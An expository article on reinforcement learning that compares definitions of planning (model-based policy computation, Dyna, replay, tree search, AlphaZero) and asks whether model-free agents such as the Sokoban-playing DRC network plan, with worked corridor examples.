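# What counts as planning in reinforcement learning, and whether model-free agents plan

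## Decision problems, policies, value functions and models

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns from rewards which actions to take. After each action, the agent receives a number that scores the result, but it isn't shown the right action. It gradually changes its behaviour to collect a larger total over time. Programs trained this way have played backgammon and Atari video games at the level of human experts.

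Some tasks seem to require foresight. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares but cannot pull them, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. In *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019), Guez and colleagues trained neural networks to play Sokoban by trial and error, without a simulator to consult. One of their designs, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), outperformed other networks trained under the same restriction. According to *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), it also rivalled programs such as MuZero, which learns a predictive model of its task and uses it to look ahead. This raises the question of whether a network like DRC plans.

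Whether model-free agents plan depends on what planning is, and the field has no single definition. Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), gives two. The opening chapter defines planning as any method of choosing a course of action by considering possible future situations before the agent meets them. The eighth chapter defines it as any computation that uses a model of the environment to produce or improve a policy. A network that weighed future situations without a recognisable model would satisfy the first definition but not the second. Sutton and Barto also remark that people view learning without a model as almost the opposite of planning. Yet Bush and colleagues, in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), examined the inside of a DRC network and concluded that it does plan. Deciding whether these statements conflict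 requires exact definitions of "model", "policy" and a few other terms.

### The decision problem

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a task in which actions have delayed consequences. At each time step $t$, the agent observes a state $S_t$ and takes an action $A_t$. One step later, it receives a reward $R_{t+1}$ and observes a new state $S_{t+1}$. The function $p(s', r \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that the next state is $s'$ and the reward is $r$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. These probabilities depend only on the present state and action, which is the Markov property. For this to hold, the state must include everything about the past that affects the future. In Sokoban without time limits, the positions of the player, walls, boxes and targets are enough, so the state can leave out the order of earlier pushes.

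A corridor is a smaller example. Cells 1 to 4 lie in a row between two ends, and from each cell the agent can move one cell left or right. It receives a reward of 0.5 for entering the left end, 1 for entering the right end, and 0 for every other move. Reaching either end finishes the episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish.

The agent's objective is the return, the sum of future rewards with later rewards counting for less:

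$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and in the corridor it is 0.9. An agent that starts in cell 3 and walks right collects 0 and then 1, so its return is $0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$. With $\gamma = 0$ only the next reward would matter, so an agent in cell 1 would take the 0.5 in the next cell. This is the better choice for any discount factor below about 0.79. At 0.9 the agent does better to take the longer walk to the right, so the corridor is a very small test of foresight.

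### Policies and values

A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of each action, in every state. Sutton and Barto allow it to be anything from a lookup table to an extensive computation such as a search. The definition doesn't specify how the agent arrives at its actions, so two agents can have the same policy even if one reads actions from a table and the other works them out afresh each time.

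The value of a state under a policy, $v_\pi(s)$, is the expected return of an agent that starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. The action value $q_\pi(s, a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ in $s$ and then follows $\pi$. Both depend on the policy. If the agent in the corridor chose its direction by tossing a fair coin at every step, cell 1 would have a value of about 0.45 and cell 4 about 0.74. The optimal values $v_*(s)$ and $q_*(s, a)$ are the largest that any policy achieves. For cells 1 to 4, $v_*$ is 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1, and the optimal policy goes right everywhere.

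Optimal values obey a consistency condition, the Bellman optimality equation:

$$v_*(s) = \max_a \sum_{s', r} p(s', r \mid s, a)\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma v_*(s')\,\bigr]$$

In words, the value of a state is what the best available action brings on average, counting the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state that follows. The same condition for action values is

$$q_*(s, a) = \sum_{s', r} p(s', r \mid s, a)\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} q_*(s', a')\,\bigr]$$

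With $n$ states, the equation for $v_*$ is a system of $n$ equations in $n$ unknowns, and for a finite problem with $\gamma < 1$ it has exactly one solution. Anyone who knows $p$ can in principle solve it, for example by value iteration, which repeatedly improves an initial guess at the values until they barely change. This is impractical for large problems. Backgammon has about $10^{20}$ states, and Sutton and Barto estimate that solving its equation would take thousands of years on the fastest computers of their day.

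To act on $v_*$, an agent must look one step ahead to find which state each action leads to, so it needs to know the dynamics. With $q_*$, it only has to pick the action with the highest value in the current state. In cell 1 it would compare 0.5 for left with 0.729 for right and go right, without knowing that cell 2 exists. In the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto describe $q_*$ as a cache of the results of all one-step-ahead searches. An agent that reads from this cache behaves as if it had perfect foresight, though it considers no future situation while it acts.

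### Models

For Sutton and Barto, a model is anything the agent can use to work out in advance what its actions will lead to. It takes a state and an action as input and predicts the reward and the state that follow. A distribution model gives every possible outcome with its probability, while a sample model produces one outcome drawn according to those probabilities. For the sum of twelve dice, a sample model simulates a roll and returns the total, whereas a distribution model gives the probability of each of the 61 possible totals, which takes more work and is easier to get wrong. A distribution model can always produce samples, but a sample model is often much easier to obtain. McGill University's lecture *Model-Based RL* adds the expectation model, which predicts the average next state. This model is easier to learn, but an average of several possible states may not be a real state, so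 chaining its predictions over many steps generally fails.

In the corridor, the distinctions disappear because every move has only one possible outcome. A table with eight entries, one for each combination of cell and direction, is a complete model.

An agent may have its model from the start, as a chess program has the rules of chess, or it may learn one from experience by recording or fitting what followed each action. It may also have a model of only part of its world, like Sutton and Barto's example of a program that learns tic-tac-toe against an imperfect opponent. The program keeps a table with an estimate of its chance of winning from each position, which starts at 0.5 for positions that do not already decide the game. Before moving, it looks up the positions its possible moves would produce and usually picks the one with the highest estimate. After the move, it shifts the estimate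 for the earlier position a little towards the estimate for the later one. It can predict what its own moves do to the board but has no model of how the opponent will reply. It still learns to set traps several moves deep for a shortsighted opponent. Sutton and Barto call it striking that the method achieves the effects of planning and lookahead without a model of the opponent or an explicit search over future sequences of moves.

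### Learning with and without a model

Model-based methods use an explicit model, given or learned, to improve the agent's behaviour or to choose its actions. Model-free methods learn a policy or a value function directly from experience. The best-known of them is Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in his doctoral thesis of 1989. The agent keeps an estimate $Q(s, a)$ for each state and action. After every step it updates the estimate for the action it has just taken:

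$$Q(S_t, A_t) \leftarrow Q(S_t, A_t) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,R_{t+1} + \gamma \max_a Q(S_{t+1}, a) - Q(S_t, A_t)\,\bigr]$$

The term in brackets is the difference between a revised estimate and the old one. The revised estimate combines the reward received with the highest current estimate for the next state. The step size $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves toward the revised one.

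Suppose that all estimates for the corridor start at zero, that $\alpha$ is 0.5, and that the agent walks right from cell 3. The step into cell 4 gives no reward and changes no estimates. The step into the right end gives a reward of 1, so the estimate for going right in cell 4 rises to 0.5. On a second walk along the same route, the step from cell 3 to cell 4 still gives no reward, but the next state now has an estimate of 0.5, so the estimate for going right in cell 3 becomes $0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.225$. Information about the reward has moved back by one cell. It takes more walks, starting further to the left, to reach cell 1. The agent never stores which cell follows which.

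Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved in *Q-Learning* that the estimates converge to $q_*$ as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. The agent need not follow a good policy while it learns. Watkins and Dayan describe the method as an incremental form of dynamic programming, the family of techniques, including value iteration, that compute optimal policies from known dynamics. In a small enough problem, trial and error without a model therefore converges to the same table of action values that a planner with a perfect model would compute, which matters for the question about Sokoban.

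Sutton and Barto note that methods with a model often make fuller use of limited experience, while methods without one are simpler and avoid errors from a badly designed model. According to the lecture from McGill University, a model also helps when the reward changes but the layout of the world does not, because the agent can still use what it knows about the layout.

"Model-free" describes the training method and the parts that the designers put in, so a large neural network trained this way could still come to encode some of the dynamics in its weights. Bush and colleagues define model-free agents as those that lack *explicit* world models. The Sokoban networks were trained with IMPALA rather than Q-learning. IMPALA trains a policy and a value function together and, like Q-learning, makes its updates from experience without a model.

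### Sokoban

A Sokoban level is a grid of walls and floor squares, with some boxes and target squares. The player moves one square up, down, left or right. Walking into a box pushes it one square in the same direction if the square beyond has no wall or box. The player cannot pull boxes, and solves the level by getting every box onto a target.

Guez and colleagues turned this into a decision problem with a reward of 10 for solving the level, 1 for each box pushed onto a target, −1 for each box pushed off one, and −0.01 for every time step. An episode lasts at most 120 frames. The network receives the level as an image, with a small picture for each square.

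The player cannot undo some pushes, because boxes can be pushed but not pulled. If the player pushes a box into a corner that is not a target, the level is lost, because the player would have to stand where a wall is to push the box out. That push carries the same 0.01 penalty as a harmless step, so an agent can recognise the mistake only by taking account of what the push rules out later. Immediate rewards can also be misleading. Sometimes the player has to push a box off its target to clear a path for another, which brings an immediate penalty of 1 and is worthwhile only if the player later puts the box back and finishes the level. The order in which the player places the boxes matters for a similar reason, since a box on its target may block the only way to the next target.

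Sokoban is also hard in a formal sense. Culberson showed in 1997 that the game is PSPACE-complete, meaning that deciding whether an arbitrary level has a solution is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the level's size. No known algorithm does this quickly for all large levels, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* cites this result among the reasons for the game's popularity as a planning benchmark. But the theorem is about levels of unlimited size, so it doesn't show that an agent must search to do well on small levels of a familiar kind.

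The better argument for Sokoban as a test is probably the variety of its levels. A table with eight entries is enough to solve the corridor, but each Sokoban level has its own arrangement of walls, boxes and targets, and the training set alone in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) held 900,000 levels. An agent that solves a level it has never seen cannot be replaying a memorised solution. It may be working out a plan on the spot, or it may have learned responses to patterns of boxes and walls that carry over between levels, and we can't tell which from its score alone.

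### Five senses of planning

Part of the literature divides planning by its timing. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes background planning, which does not immediately improve the agent's next decision, from decision-time planning, which is reasoning about the decision the agent is about to make. Other uses of the word concern an agent's behaviour, the contents of its network or the knowledge it has stored. Between them, researchers use "planning" in at least these senses:

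- Computing a policy from a model: an agent plans when it uses a model of its environment to produce or improve a policy, as in value iteration or the Dyna family of algorithms.
- Looking ahead before each action: planning is what an agent does when it starts from the current state, works through possible futures and chooses its next action accordingly, as in tree search.
- Behaving as a planner would: an agent counts as planning if it acts in the way one would expect of a planner, for example by solving more puzzles when it has extra time to compute before it moves.
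- Holding an internal plan that causes the action: a network plans if its activations represent actions or states that lie ahead, and if changing those activations changes what it does in the corresponding way.
- Storing a finished plan: a policy or value function can hold the results of earlier planning, so that an agent which merely looks up its next action is carrying out a plan.

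## Planning as computing a policy from a model: value iteration and Dyna

Sutton and Barto use the first of these senses in chapter 8 of their textbook. Their definition specifies only that planning takes a model as input and produces a new or better policy. The computation may run overnight on an engineer's computer or between two moves of a game, and it may look one step ahead or fifty.

In one of their examples, a program computes a policy from a model without any agent acting in the environment. Jack manages two car rental sites and decides each night how many cars to move between them. Each site holds at most 20 cars, so there are 441 possible states. Jack knows the average numbers of requests and returns, the income from a rental and the cost of moving a car, which together form a complete model. The program starts from the policy of never moving a car. It computes the value of every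 state under that policy, changes the policy wherever another choice has a higher value, and repeats the two steps. This method, policy iteration, reaches the optimal policy after four rounds of changes.

The case for such a wide definition rests on what planning and learning have in common. According to Sutton and Barto, every method that plans over states uses backups to compute a value function on the way to a better policy. Learning methods use the same backups, but apply them to transitions from the environment instead of transitions simulated by a model. Sutton and Barto turn Q-learning into a planner by changing only the source of its data. Their program picks a state and an action at random, gets a reward and a next state from a sample model, and applies the usual Q-learning update. It converges to the optimal policy for the model under the same conditions that make Q-learning converge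 to the optimal policy for the environment.

The McGill University lecture teaches the same definition and calls the view behind it "unusual". Most people probably picture planning as comparing sequences of actions, which value iteration never does. The corridor shows why this difference matters less than it seems.

### Value iteration on the corridor

Value iteration turns the Bellman optimality equation into an update rule. It starts from any guess $v_0$, and each sweep recomputes the value of every state from the results of the sweep before:

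$$v_{k+1}(s) = \max_a \sum_{s', r} p(s', r \mid s, a)\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma v_k(s')\,\bigr]$$

Every move in the corridor has a single outcome, so the new value of a cell is the larger of two numbers, one for going left and one for going right. If all values start at zero, the first sweep changes only the two cells that are one move from a reward, setting cell 1 to 0.5 and cell 4 to 1. Later sweeps spread these rewards to the cells between them.

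| Sweeps completed | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Going left from cell 1 | Going right from cell 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.405 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.729 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.729 |

The last two columns show the comparison an agent in cell 1 would make using the values available after each sweep. After two sweeps it would still go left, because the value of cell 2 reflects only the small reward on the left. The third sweep raises the value of cell 2 to 0.81, and the agent would now go right. The stored value of cell 1 stays at 0.5 until the fourth sweep raises it. A fifth sweep changes nothing, so the values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation.

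After $k$ sweeps, the value of a cell is the largest discounted reward that the agent can collect from there in $k$ moves, which is what a search $k$ moves deep would find. This is clear for one sweep. If it holds after $k$ sweeps, it also holds after $k+1$, because the next sweep chooses the best first move and adds the discounted best result of $k$ further moves. Choosing an action from the stored values looks one more move ahead. An agent that chooses after three sweeps therefore acts as if it had searched four moves deep, which is just far enough to reach the right end from cell 1.

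Listing sequences of moves takes far more computation than sweeping through the states. With two options at each step, a program that listed sequences of 20 moves could face more than a million of them from one starting point. Twenty sweeps of the corridor take 160 one-step calculations and cover all four starting cells. Sweeping takes less computation because the value function stores one number for what can follow each state. All the sequences that pass through that state share the number, so the program never works out the same continuation twice.

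Sutton makes the same comparison with search in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*. He writes that dynamic programming considers single actions, never whole sequences, yet a series of searches, each typically one move deep, gives the same result as an arbitrarily deep search. He calls this relaxation planning. Value iteration has foresight, if foresight means choosing an action now based on rewards several moves away.

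### Dyna

Value iteration needs a complete model before it begins. Sutton (1990), in *Integrated Architectures for Learning, Planning, and Reacting Based on Approximating Dynamic Programming*, presented a family of agents called Dyna that learn a model while they act and plan with whatever they have learned so far. The best-known member, Dyna-Q, adds a model to Q-learning. In the textbook version, the agent goes through these steps at every moment of real time:

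1. It observes the current state and picks an action, usually the one with the highest estimate $Q(s, a)$ and occasionally a random one.
2. It carries out the action and receives a reward and a next state.
3. It applies the Q-learning update to the state and action it has just left.
4. It writes the reward and the next state into the model's entry for that state and action, replacing any earlier record. This assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result.
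5. It repeats the following $n$ times: pick at random a state it has visited and an action it has taken there, read the predicted reward and next state from the model, and apply the Q-learning update to that pair.

Without the last two steps, the algorithm is ordinary Q-learning. Sutton and Barto call the update in step 3 learning and the identical update in step 5 planning.

Suppose an agent with no other experience starts in cell 1 of the corridor, with all estimates at zero and a step size of 1, and walks right to the end. With Q-learning alone, the reward's effect on the estimates again moves back one cell per walk, so the estimate for going right in cell 1 reaches 0.729 only on the fourth walk. A Dyna-Q agent has four entries in its model after the first walk. If it then simulates going right from cells 3, 2 and 1, in that order, its estimates for those moves become 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729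 without another real step.

The comparison is a little unfair to model-free learning, because an agent without a model could also learn the 0.729 for cell 1 after one walk if it waited until the end and credited each move with the discounted reward that followed. Sutton and Barto hint at this in an exercise, where they remark that one-step learning looks particularly poor beside Dyna. Fast learning is therefore weak evidence of planning. Dyna does keep one advantage, because it can pass a new value to states that the agent visited earlier by other routes, while the multi-step learner updates only the moves in the walk it has just finished.

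In Sutton and Barto's maze experiment, an agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal in a maze with 47 open squares. Every agent took about 1,700 steps to find the goal the first time. The agent without planning then needed about 25 episodes to come close to the best route, while agents with five and 50 simulated updates per real step needed about five and three episodes, respectively. Halfway through the second episode, the agent without planning had learned only the last move before the goal, while the one with 50 simulated updates had learned a sensible direction for a large part of the maze. But the agent with 50 simulated updates makes 51 times as many updates per real step as the one without planning, so Dyna reduces the experience needed but not necessarily the computation.

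### Choosing what to simulate

Dyna-Q picks its simulated transitions at random, which wastes most of them. After the first walk in the corridor, simulating a move from cell 1 has no effect until the estimate for cell 2 has changed. The agent has four recorded transitions and must draw the right three in order, with other draws allowed in between. This takes twelve simulated updates on average instead of three.

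Prioritized sweeping, which Moore and Atkeson and, independently, Peng and Williams published in 1993, makes the updates with the largest effect first. The agent keeps a queue of state-action pairs, ranked by how much an update would change each pair's estimate, and a threshold keeps out pairs whose estimates would barely change. When the agent reaches the right end for the first time, the pair "cell 4, right" enters the queue with a priority of 1. The agent updates it and then searches the model for every transition that leads into cell 4. It finds "cell 3, right", whose estimate would now rise by 0.9, and adds it to the queue. Updating that pair adds "cell 2, right" with a priority of 0.81, and updating that one adds "cell 1, right" with 0.729. After the last update the queue is empty, and the agent stops without having made any useless updates.

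In mazes, prioritized sweeping often finds the optimal solution five to ten times faster than choosing updates at random. Moore and Atkeson used it to move a rod past obstacles to a goal. The problem has 14,400 potential states, and Sutton and Barto consider it probably too large for methods without priorities.

Besides working backward from a changed value, a planner can focus its effort by updating only the states the agent is likely to meet. In a racing problem from the textbook, a car can reach 9,115 states from the starting line, but good driving passes through only 599 of them. Value iteration with full sweeps made about 253,000 updates before its values settled. Real-time dynamic programming, which applies the same update only to states that come up as the car drives, needed about 128,000 and produced equally good driving.

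When actions have random results, the planner also has to decide how thorough each update should be. If an action has $b$ equally likely next states, a full backup costs about $b$ times as much as a backup from one sampled outcome. Suppose that the initial error is 1 and that the values of the next states are correct. Sutton and Barto show that after $t$ sampled backups the error has fallen to

$$\sqrt{\frac{b-1}{b\,t}}$$

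With 1,000 possible outcomes, 50 samples take a twentieth of the computation of a full backup and reduce the error to about 0.14. On large problems, a planner with limited time usually does better with many rough updates than with a few exact ones. A sample model is enough for rough updates, so the planner doesn't need explicit probabilities.

### When the model is wrong

If the model is wrong, planning may find a policy that works well in the model but poorly in the world. The consequences depend on whether the model predicts too much reward or too little. In one of Sutton's experiments, agents spent 1,000 steps learning a short route through a maze. He then blocked that route and opened a longer one. The Dyna-Q agents found the new route after about 800 further steps. Their model still predicted a reward along the old path, so they went there, failed to get through and corrected the model.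 A different Dyna agent, which stored its policy separately from its values, obtained almost no further reward.

Errors of the opposite kind, in which the model misses a better option, can last indefinitely. In a second experiment, Sutton let the agents learn a long route for 3,000 steps and then opened a shortcut while leaving the long route in place. Ordinary Dyna-Q never used the shortcut. Its model did not contain the new path, so each simulated update continued to favor the long route. Sutton and Barto point out that more planning made the agent less likely to discover the shortcut.

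Sutton's remedy, Dyna-Q+, rewards the agent for testing old beliefs. The agent records the number of time steps $\tau$ since it last tried each action in each state. In the textbook version, a simulated transition with a modelled reward $r$ counts as if it had brought

$$r + \kappa\sqrt{\tau}$$

where $\kappa$ is a small constant. Suppose that the reward at the left end of the corridor rises from 0.5 to 0.8 after an agent has settled on going right. Going left from cell 1 is now better than the 0.729 on the right, but the model still holds the old figure of 0.5. With $\kappa = 0.01$, and counting only the bonus for that one move, the agent tries the left end again once about 525 steps have passed since its last visit. The planning updates also spread such bonuses backward, so an agent can carry out a long series of moves in order to test something far away.

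In Sutton's experiment, only Dyna-Q+ found the shortcut. Before the change, it earned reward at a slightly lower rate because it kept checking things that had stayed the same. Sutton notes that in a world that never changes, Dyna-Q+ eventually does worse than the version without a bonus.

### Planning in imagined rollouts

Sutton's agents stored everything in tables, which is possible only in small problems, and he listed this among the limits of his results. Later researchers replaced the tables with neural networks. The Dreamer agents are the most prominent example. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis, Ba and colleagues, 2025) describes the third version, DreamerV3.

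DreamerV3 learns a model that compresses each observation into a compact internal state and predicts the next internal state, the reward and whether the episode continues. To train the policy network, it starts from the internal states of stored experience and runs the policy inside the model for 15 steps from each one, producing imagined rollouts. A second network, the critic, estimates the values of the states in these rollouts, and training adjusts the policy to raise the estimated return. The critic also accounts for rewards beyond the fifteenth step, much as the stored values in the corridor let a one-step comparison account for a reward four moves away. In the real environment, the policy network picks actions without simulating anything, so all of the agent's planning is background planning.

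With one set of training settings, DreamerV3 performed well on more than 150 tasks, including video games and the control of simulated robots. It was the first agent to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human examples or a hand-made sequence of easier tasks. Collecting diamonds requires a long sequence of preparatory steps with few rewards along the way. According to the lecture from McGill University, an earlier version of Dreamer and the related agent PlaNet performed comparably to model-free methods while using much less data. Dyna showed the same advantage in the maze.

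Dreamer 4, the agent in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), learned its model and a first policy from recordings of people playing Minecraft, then improved the policy in imagined rollouts. It obtained diamonds without interacting with the game during training. Dyna mixes real and simulated updates, but Dreamer 4 made all of its trial-and-error improvement inside a model, so it is about as pure a case of Sutton and Barto's definition of planning as the car rental problem.

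Unlike a table of past observations, a learned network can generate states that don't exist. Zhao studied agents that use generative models to propose target states for planning, and found that most of them pursued targets they could never reach. Zhao trained an additional component to estimate whether a target was feasible and reject it if not, and reports significant improvements in several kinds of planning agent. The experiments included background planning, where an update based on an impossible target can corrupt the stored values.

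### Whether replaying stored experience is planning

Many model-free agents, such as DeepMind's Atari-playing DQN, store their transitions and learn from them repeatedly. This practice, called experience replay, resembles Dyna's simulated updates closely enough to complicate the definition of planning.

After one walk to the right along the corridor, the Dyna-Q agent's model has four rows, each with a state, an action, a reward and a next state. A replay agent's memory would have the same four rows. If both agents go through the rows from right to left, they perform the same calculations and get the same values of 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729. It would be odd to say that only the Dyna-Q agent has planned.

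Researchers have drawn the line between replay and planning in different places. Lin (1992), in *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based on Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*, treated them as separate. He tested two basic learning methods, each alone and with one of three additions: replay, planning with a learned action model, or lessons from a teacher. He also warned that replay becomes harmful if the environment changes, since old experiences may no longer be true.

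Van Seijen and Sutton (2015), in *A Deeper Look at Planning as Learning from Replay*, gave reasons to doubt that there is a sharp line between model-free replay and planning with a model. They write that one can regard the stored experiences as a model, or regard replay as a way to do without one. They proved that a particular model-based method for evaluating a policy produces exactly the same sequence of value functions as a particular model-free method with replay. They also constructed a general replay method that behaves like a model-free learner at one setting and like a version of Dyna at another.

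In *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019) asked what a learned network model adds. They count replay as a form of planning because the agent uses more computation, without new data, to improve its predictions and behaviour. Stored transitions contain no model error, so they expected replay to do at least as well as a model used only to generate transitions from already observed states for model-free updates. They tested this on Atari games with limited experience, where a version of DQN that replayed its data more often learned more than SimPLe, an agent that trained its policy inside a learned video-prediction model.

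That result counts against one use of models, but Dreamer's later success shows that it doesn't extend to all of them. Unlike a store of transitions, a model can predict the result of an action the agent has never tried in a given state, as long as it generalises correctly. It can also simulate the agent's current policy for many steps, whereas stored sequences come from older policies. Van Hasselt and his co-authors also suggest running the model backward to update states that might have come before a real one. If the backward model is wrong, the agent changes the value of a state that doesn't exist, which does less harm than giving a real state a wrong value.

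A searchable memory of transitions meets Sutton and Barto's broad definition of a model for every state and action it contains. If we apply that definition consistently, replay counts as planning with a very limited model. Many agents commonly called model-free then plan during training, so the definition does little to separate them from model-based agents. Requiring a model to predict the outcomes of untried actions would exclude replay, but it would also exclude the basic version of Dyna-Q, which simulates only actions it has taken before.

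### Offline computation and missing models

Suppose an engineer runs value iteration on the corridor and gives a robot the result, an arrow to the right in every cell. The computation is planning under Sutton and Barto's definition, but it seems wrong to say that the robot planned, since it only follows arrows. The glossary in Zhao's thesis defines planning in a way closer to everyday use, as the reasoning process of deciding what actions to take in the future, and the robot does no such reasoning.

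The best reply is that the definition covers only the computation, not who runs it, when they run it, or who uses the result. Value iteration therefore counts as planning regardless of who ran it and when. Timing is covered by the separate distinction between background and decision-time planning. Dyna shows why it is useful to keep these questions apart. It runs simulated updates between the agent's moves, and one of them may improve a choice the agent faces two steps later. In his early summary of the Dyna results, Sutton described this as planning at execution time, while the textbook classes it as background planning. If the definition required planning to happen at the right moment, it would also have to specify how close to a choice the computation must be.

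The other main objection concerns networks trained without a model, such as the DRC agent that plays Sokoban. Read strictly, the definition implies that DRC does not plan during training or play, however well it solves new levels. Bush and colleagues would then be misusing the word when they conclude that it plans.

However, Sutton and Barto define a model by its function, so it doesn't have to be built as a separate part. If some of the network's activations predict where a box will be after a push, and the network uses those predictions to choose better actions, then it computes an improved policy from a model and satisfies the definition of planning. The drawback is that applying the definition to such a network requires examining its internal workings.

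A table of action values predicts total future reward, but it isn't a model. Its entry for going right in cell 1 is 0.729, and you can't tell from this number that the move leads to cell 2 or that the reward is four moves away. If such a table counted as a model, every agent with a value function would have one, and Q-learning would be planning from its first update. To apply the definition to a trained network, we therefore need evidence that the network predicts next states and rewards, and that its choice of action depends on those predictions.

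## Planning as looking ahead before each action: tree search with given and learned models

Under a narrower definition than Sutton and Barto's, only decision-time planning counts, in which the agent uses a model to predict and evaluate the consequences of its possible actions in its current state. This fits the everyday sense of the word, in which a robot that follows stored arrows is not planning. Alver and Precup (2022), in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe decision-time planning as a computation whose output is one action for the current state. The agent usually discards the value estimates it computed and starts again in the next state.

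This definition also settles the dispute over replay by excluding it, since an agent that replays old transitions doesn't start from its current state. The drawback is that the definition also excludes Dyna's simulated updates and Dreamer's imagined rollouts, however much they improve the policy.

### Why look ahead from the current state

The main argument for planning this way is that the agent considers only what could follow from its current state. A program that instead sweeps through all $10^{20}$ states of backgammon does nearly all of its work on positions that will never come up in the game it is playing.

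Looking further ahead can also make up for poor stored values. After two sweeps of value iteration on the corridor, an agent in cell 1 that looks one move ahead still goes left. Going right twice leads to cell 3, whose stored value is already 0.9, so going right is worth $0.9^2 \times 0.9 = 0.729$ from cell 1, compared with 0.5 for going left. An agent that looks two moves ahead therefore goes right, using the same stored values.

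The McGill University lecture presents heuristic search, the classical form of this idea, as a deeper version of picking the best next state. Decision-time planning therefore comes in degrees. On the narrow view, an agent that acts on the optimal state values $v_*$ plans a little, because it has to look one move ahead, while an agent that reads its actions from $q_*$ behaves identically but doesn't plan.

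### Monte Carlo tree search

Listing every sequence of moves soon becomes impractical, so many planners sample some of them instead. In the simplest version, Monte Carlo search, the program tries each available action several times in the model, then plays on with some fixed policy, and picks the action with the best average return. Tesauro and Galperin used it for backgammon in the 1990s.

The corridor shows the weakness of this method. Suppose the program is in cell 1 and finishes each rollout by choosing every move with a coin toss. Going left brings 0.5. Going right brings about 0.40 on average, because random moves from cell 2 often lead back to the left end or take a long time to reach the right end. The program wrongly goes left, and more rollouts would only confirm that choice.

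Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which dates from 2006, fixes this by improving the later moves of the rollouts as well as the first. Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, explain that Monte Carlo search keeps statistics only for the actions available now, while MCTS keeps them at deeper levels too. It stores them in a tree whose root is the current state. Each simulation has four steps:

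1. Selection: starting at the root, the program moves down the tree it has built so far, choosing an action at each state by a rule that weighs good results against lack of information.
2. Expansion: when it reaches an action that it has not tried, it uses the model to predict the next state and adds that state to the tree.
3. Simulation: from the new state, it plays on with a simple policy, often a random one, and records the return.
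4. Backup: it passes the return back up the path, raising the visit count of every action on it and updating that action's average return.

The best-known selection rule is UCT, which Kocsis and Szepesvári introduced. In each state, the program picks the action with the highest score

$$\bar{Q}(s,a) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

where $\bar{Q}(s,a)$ is the average return of action $a$ so far, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the state, $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the program has tried the action there, and $c$ is a constant that sets how much the program explores. The second term is a bonus for actions that the program has tried rarely.

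Suppose that a state has 20 visits. The program has tried action $a$ 12 times with an average of 0.60, and action $b$ 8 times with an average of 0.50. With $c = 1$, the scores are

$$0.60 + \sqrt{\tfrac{\ln 20}{12}} \approx 1.10 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.50 + \sqrt{\tfrac{\ln 20}{8}} \approx 1.11$$

so the program tries $b$, although $a$ has done better so far. If this simulation returns 0, the score of $b$ drops to about 1.03 and the program goes back to $a$. If it returns 1, the score of $b$ rises to about 1.14 and the program tries $b$ again.

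In the corridor, the program applies the same rule in cell 2 whenever a simulation passes through it. Even with random play afterwards, going right from there gives a higher average return than going left (0.48 against 0.40), so more and more simulations go right. The average return of a first move right then rises from 0.40 towards 0.729, passing the 0.5 for a first move left.

When time runs out, the program usually plays the root action with the most visits. It then observes the real next state and searches again. MCTS needs only a sample model, but the program must be able to set that model to any state as often as needed.

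### AlphaZero

Random play is a poor guide to who is winning in Go or chess. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength in Go, chess and shogi, replaces random play with a neural network. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each move, called the policy prior, and an estimate of the position's value. When the search adds a position to the tree, it passes this value estimate back up the path instead of playing the game out to the end.

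The prior enters the selection rule. A simplified form of the score is

$$Q(s,a) + C\,\pi(a \mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the prior and $C$ is about 1.25 in the settings usual for MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, as long as the visit counts are small. Take the same 12 and 8 visits as before. If the network gives $a$ a probability of 0.8 and $b$ 0.2, the scores are 0.94 and 0.62, and the search continues with $a$. If the probabilities are the other way round, the scores are 0.69 and 1.00, and it tries $b$. The bonus shrinks as visits accumulate, so a strong result can eventually outweigh the network's first opinion.

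AlphaZero learns by playing against itself. At every position it runs a search and chooses its move according to how often the search visited each one. After the game, training moves the network's value estimates towards the final result and its move probabilities towards the proportions of visits. If the network gave two moves 0.5 each and the search visited them 12 and 8 times, the new targets are 0.6 and 0.4. The next search then starts from better probabilities and produces better targets. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same cycle of improvement in MuZero.

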